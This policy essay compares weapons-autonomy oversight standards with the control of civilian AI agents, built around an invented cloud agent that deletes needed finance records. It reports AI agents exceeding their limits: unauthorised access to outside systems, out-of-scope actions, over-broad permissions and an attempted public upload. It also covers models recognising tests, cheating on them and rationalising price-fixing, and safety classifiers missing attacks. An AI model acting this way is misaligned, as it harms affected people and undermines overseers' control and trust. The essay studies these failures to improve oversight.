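Six elements of the weapons standards depend on conditions that civilian agents, or the companies using them, usually do not meet. An invented case shows what can go wrong.

An engineer tells an agent to "cut cloud costs" at a company that rents its computing and storage. The agent may spend at most 200 euros and may work only inside the company's own cloud account. It finds 40,000 gigabytes of files that nobody has opened for 90 days. Storing them costs 800 euros a month, at 0.02 euros per gigabyte, so the agent deletes them with 400 separate commands. It spends nothing and never leaves the account. The following April, the finance team looks for records it opens once a year to prepare the financial accounts, and finds that the agent has deleted the only copy.

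### Approval at the moment of action

Several weapons standards require a person to decide close to the use of force. This makes sense when harm has a recognisable starting point, such as a strike, but the cloud agent's work has none. Each of its 400 commands deletes a folder that nobody has used lately, and an engineer who looked at any single command would probably approve it. The mistake is the assumption behind all of them, that nobody needs a file they have not opened for 90 days.

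People who use coding agents already receive requests like these and rarely refuse. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

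Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent). Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

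Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people interrupt it less. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The company's data from real use also showed less harm in auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The evidence that people catch little when they approve commands one by one is stronger than the evidence on how much safer the classifier is.

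The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some probably just want a different design, but a plan at least gives them a decision worth thinking about. In the cloud example, the engineer could review "delete everything unopened for 90 days" and ask other teams whether it was safe. Approving the plan could therefore replace approving each command, as long as the agent has to ask for approval again when the plan changes.

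As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving the agent's actions to supervising it. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. After about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. An engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent write all his code without approvals, but checks each review it writes of a colleague's work because he saves his attention for actions that affect other people.

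### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

An approval step that catches little can still reassure people that a system is safe. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) runs roughly as follows:

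1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect.
3. The condition therefore creates a false sense of security and makes flawed algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can shift the blame to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

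Green co-wrote an op-ed warning policymakers not to present even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to AI harm, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). He told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

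The 13.6 per cent catch rate supports the second premise for quick approvals, but the premise is weaker for slower decisions because people do push back on plans. A government could also object that dropping the human requirement might leave nobody able to stop a bad decision. Green's proposal answers this objection because it allows human oversight that is supported by evidence. The objection that an institution can approve things as carelessly as a tired reviewer is harder to answer, since public review helps only if the reviewers have time, expertise and the power to refuse.

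Green wrote about governments, whose decisions affect people who never chose the algorithm. A programmer who switches off an agent's permission checks and loses an afternoon's work mainly hurts themselves. The finance team in the cloud example is closer to Green's case, because it never agreed to the agent's use and had no chance to object.

A classifier that replaces human reviewers can also create false security. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Green's demand for evidence should apply to every check, human or automated. A company that relies on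 a check should know how many dangerous actions it catches.

### Split responsibility in place of a chain of command

A military commander can order an operator to stop, and a court can punish an operator who refuses. Nobody has that authority over everyone involved in the cloud agent. One company developed the underlying model, a second deployed the agent and gave it access, and an engineer at the second company told it what to do. The second company can discipline the engineer, but neither of them can give orders to the developer, and a contract may be all that connects the two companies.

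Knowledge is also split among the people involved. The developer may know from its tests that the model tends to treat old files as unwanted, and the finance team knows that it needs some old files every April, but the engineer knows neither. Nobody satisfies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because nobody both understands the system and accepts the blame for it.

Regulators could replace the chain of command with duties that match what each party can do. The developer would have to disclose known failures and announce changes to the model. The deploying company would set the agent's permissions, keep backups and maintain a way to stop it. The user would define the task and consult the people whose data or work it affects.

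Dividing the duties this way still lets each party blame the others. The deploying company could therefore be responsible to outsiders for the whole result, then recover its costs from the developer if the model was at fault. A customer who lost data would not have to find out which party made the mistake. Small companies may be unable to negotiate such terms with a large developer, so the law would probably have to impose the duty to disclose.

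### No law that defines a wrong result

The weapons standards can refer to "judgement" without defining it in much detail because IHL requires a commander to judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. People who disagree about the answers still know what the judgement is meant to decide.

Some civilian tasks have comparable rules. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model rationalised taking part in price-fixing in a business test. Competition law in many countries forbids this, so a reviewer could call the result wrong without asking what the business wanted. The cloud example is less clear. The agent did what the instruction asked and kept to its budget. Tax law may require the company to keep some financial records, but no law lists which other files its staff will need.

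The deploying company therefore has to define a wrongful outcome before the agent starts. It could list conditions that an auditor can check and that must still hold when the work is finished, such as that every team can open the files it has marked as necessary and that the company can restore anything else within a day.

No list will cover everything, so the company also needs a rule for uncertain cases. It can borrow the logic of proportionality and compare the gain from an action with the harm it might cause. Suppose an archive costs a tenth as much as ordinary storage, or 80 euros a month for all the old files. Archiving them saves 720 euros a month, and deleting them saves only 80 euros more. If losing a file that somebody needs would cost the company 50,000 euros, then:

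break-even chance of needing the files = extra yearly saving ÷ cost of the loss = (80 × 12) ÷ 50,000 ≈ 1.9 per cent

The company should archive the files unless it is about 98 per cent sure that nobody will need any of them that year. This calculation leaves out many things that matter in war, where no one should simply put a price on harm to civilians. It works here because the company would bear most of the loss itself. If the files belonged to customers, the company would also need their consent.

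### Perimeters on a network

A search area restrains a munition because the munition can leave only by flying across the boundary, and its range is limited. On a network, an AI agent can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one in the same building. Its reach depends on connections, passwords and permissions, which can change without anyone noticing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during tests that should have had no internet connection. An outside partner had built the tests, so Anthropic was relying on a boundary it had not set up.

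Closing accidental gaps is not enough. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Monitoring matters because a company cannot respond to a breach it has not noticed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect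 a loss of control has not kept up with the agents' capabilities.

A company can replace a geographic boundary with a list of systems the agent may contact, and block all others by default. It also needs rules about which data may go where. Inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated check stopped it. Both destinations might be acceptable for some files, so a rule based only on the destination could have missed the problem.

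None of this would have saved the finance records, because the agent deleted them from inside the company's account. The company also needs limits within the account, such as letting the agent read usage figures for every team but delete only files that belong to the engineer's team. These limits need checking too. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

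### "Appropriate" judgement without a reviewing authority

The United States directive leaves "appropriate" judgement undefined, but for some weapons it at least requires officials outside the programme to agree. Most civilian agents have no such requirement for outside agreement. In the cloud example, the engineer who gets credit for a lower bill also decides how much checking the agent needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also relies on what is "appropriate", and will cover only high-risk systems.

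Even at leading AI companies, an outside reviewer may depend on the company's permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but the arrangement would have allowed the company to suppress a damaging review.

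The reviewers expect the terms of future reviews to be different. For a separate investigation of the four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems, the company agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information. This gives a reviewer better evidence, but not the power to stop a model's release.

For highly capable models, governments could require a review that the developer cannot veto. The reviewers would need information beyond the developer's own account of the model, and either the authority to delay a release or a duty to publish their objections.

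Outside approval would be excessive for an agent that tidies up storage. The company could instead give a veto to someone who does not benefit from the saving, such as the data's owner, and replace "appropriate" with a number. If any deletion of more than 100 gigabytes needed the owner's consent, the agent could not have removed the finance team's records in a large batch without the team hearing about it. The limit would have to apply to the total of related commands, because the agent's 400 deletions averaged exactly 100 gigabytes each and none would have exceeded it alone.

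### Tests that a model may recognise

Realistic tests help predict what a munition will do because its sensor responds the same way on a test range as in battle if the conditions match. An AI model, however, may recognise a test and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier but were close to American ones by June 2026.

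Models can identify a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Testers therefore cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model's output mentions a possible test.

Suspicion of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment and calls it tentative. Adding one line to a task to say that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a single task, and peralice chose that line because it had been the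 most revealing change in an earlier experiment.

Anthropic's own audits also found signs that awareness of a test affects what a model does. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, reviewers linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company reported little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

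*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The main problem may therefore be a model's guess about what the testers want.

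A gap in either direction makes testing weaker evidence of predictability. The earlier calculation of how many successful runs rule out a given failure rate assumes the same rate in testing and in use. If the cloud agent failed in 0.1 per cent of tests but 3 per cent of real tasks, it would still pass 100 tests in a row about 90 per cent of the time.

Making tests more like real use is part of the answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and replays them with a new model before its release. This gives the model fewer artificial clues that it is being tested. The replays can cover only what users have already done, so they may miss harm from a new capability or a new kind of task.

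Companies can also stop treating tests as final proof. The company in the example could let the cloud agent propose deletions for several months without permission to carry them out, then count how many of the proposed files someone later opened. The company would see what mistakes the agent makes with real data, regardless of what the agent had guessed about its tests. But a trial from May to December would have missed the records that the finance team opens in April.

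### Where civilian rules should be stricter

Civilian agents also have advantages that weapons lack. A company can often restore a file, cancel an order or reverse a transfer, but nobody can bring back a person killed by mistake. The company can also record everything the agent does, because the agent works through software the company controls. And most civilian tasks can wait. The sailor in Case A may have ten seconds before a missile arrives, while the cloud bill can stay high for another week without serious harm.

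These differences remove some of the excuses for weak control. The ICRC asks for supervision of weapons only as far as feasible, and under the December 2025 draft of the Geneva text, a self-destruct mechanism was acceptable when people could not deactivate a weapon in time. A rule for civilian agents could require a complete record of the agent's actions, a stop function that the company tests regularly and, wherever possible, a period in which somebody can undo them. Agents that defend networks against attacks may need an exception, because delay can be dangerous there too.

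The right control depends on whether the company can reverse the action:

| Agent's action | Can the company reverse it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file with saved earlier versions | Yes, within minutes | Record the change and let the agent continue |
| Deletes stored data | Only if a copy exists | Archive the data first and delete it after a waiting period |
| Pays a supplier | Sometimes | Cap the amount and delay the payment |
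| Publishes data or emails customers | Usually not | A person approves the exact content and recipients |

The waiting period has to fit how people use the data. The finance team opens some records only once a year, so saving them would have taken a delay of 13 months rather than 30 days. Archiving all 40,000 gigabytes for 13 months would cost 1,040 euros.

Records help most if someone can act on them in time. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can review an agent's actions as they happen and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. Inside Anthropic, an agent once tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of specialised chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a log alone would only have helped explain the damage afterwards.

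This advantage may shrink. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. That makes it more important to record what the agent did, such as which files it deleted. The company should also practise restoring files from its backups, because a deletion is reversible only if someone can restore the files.
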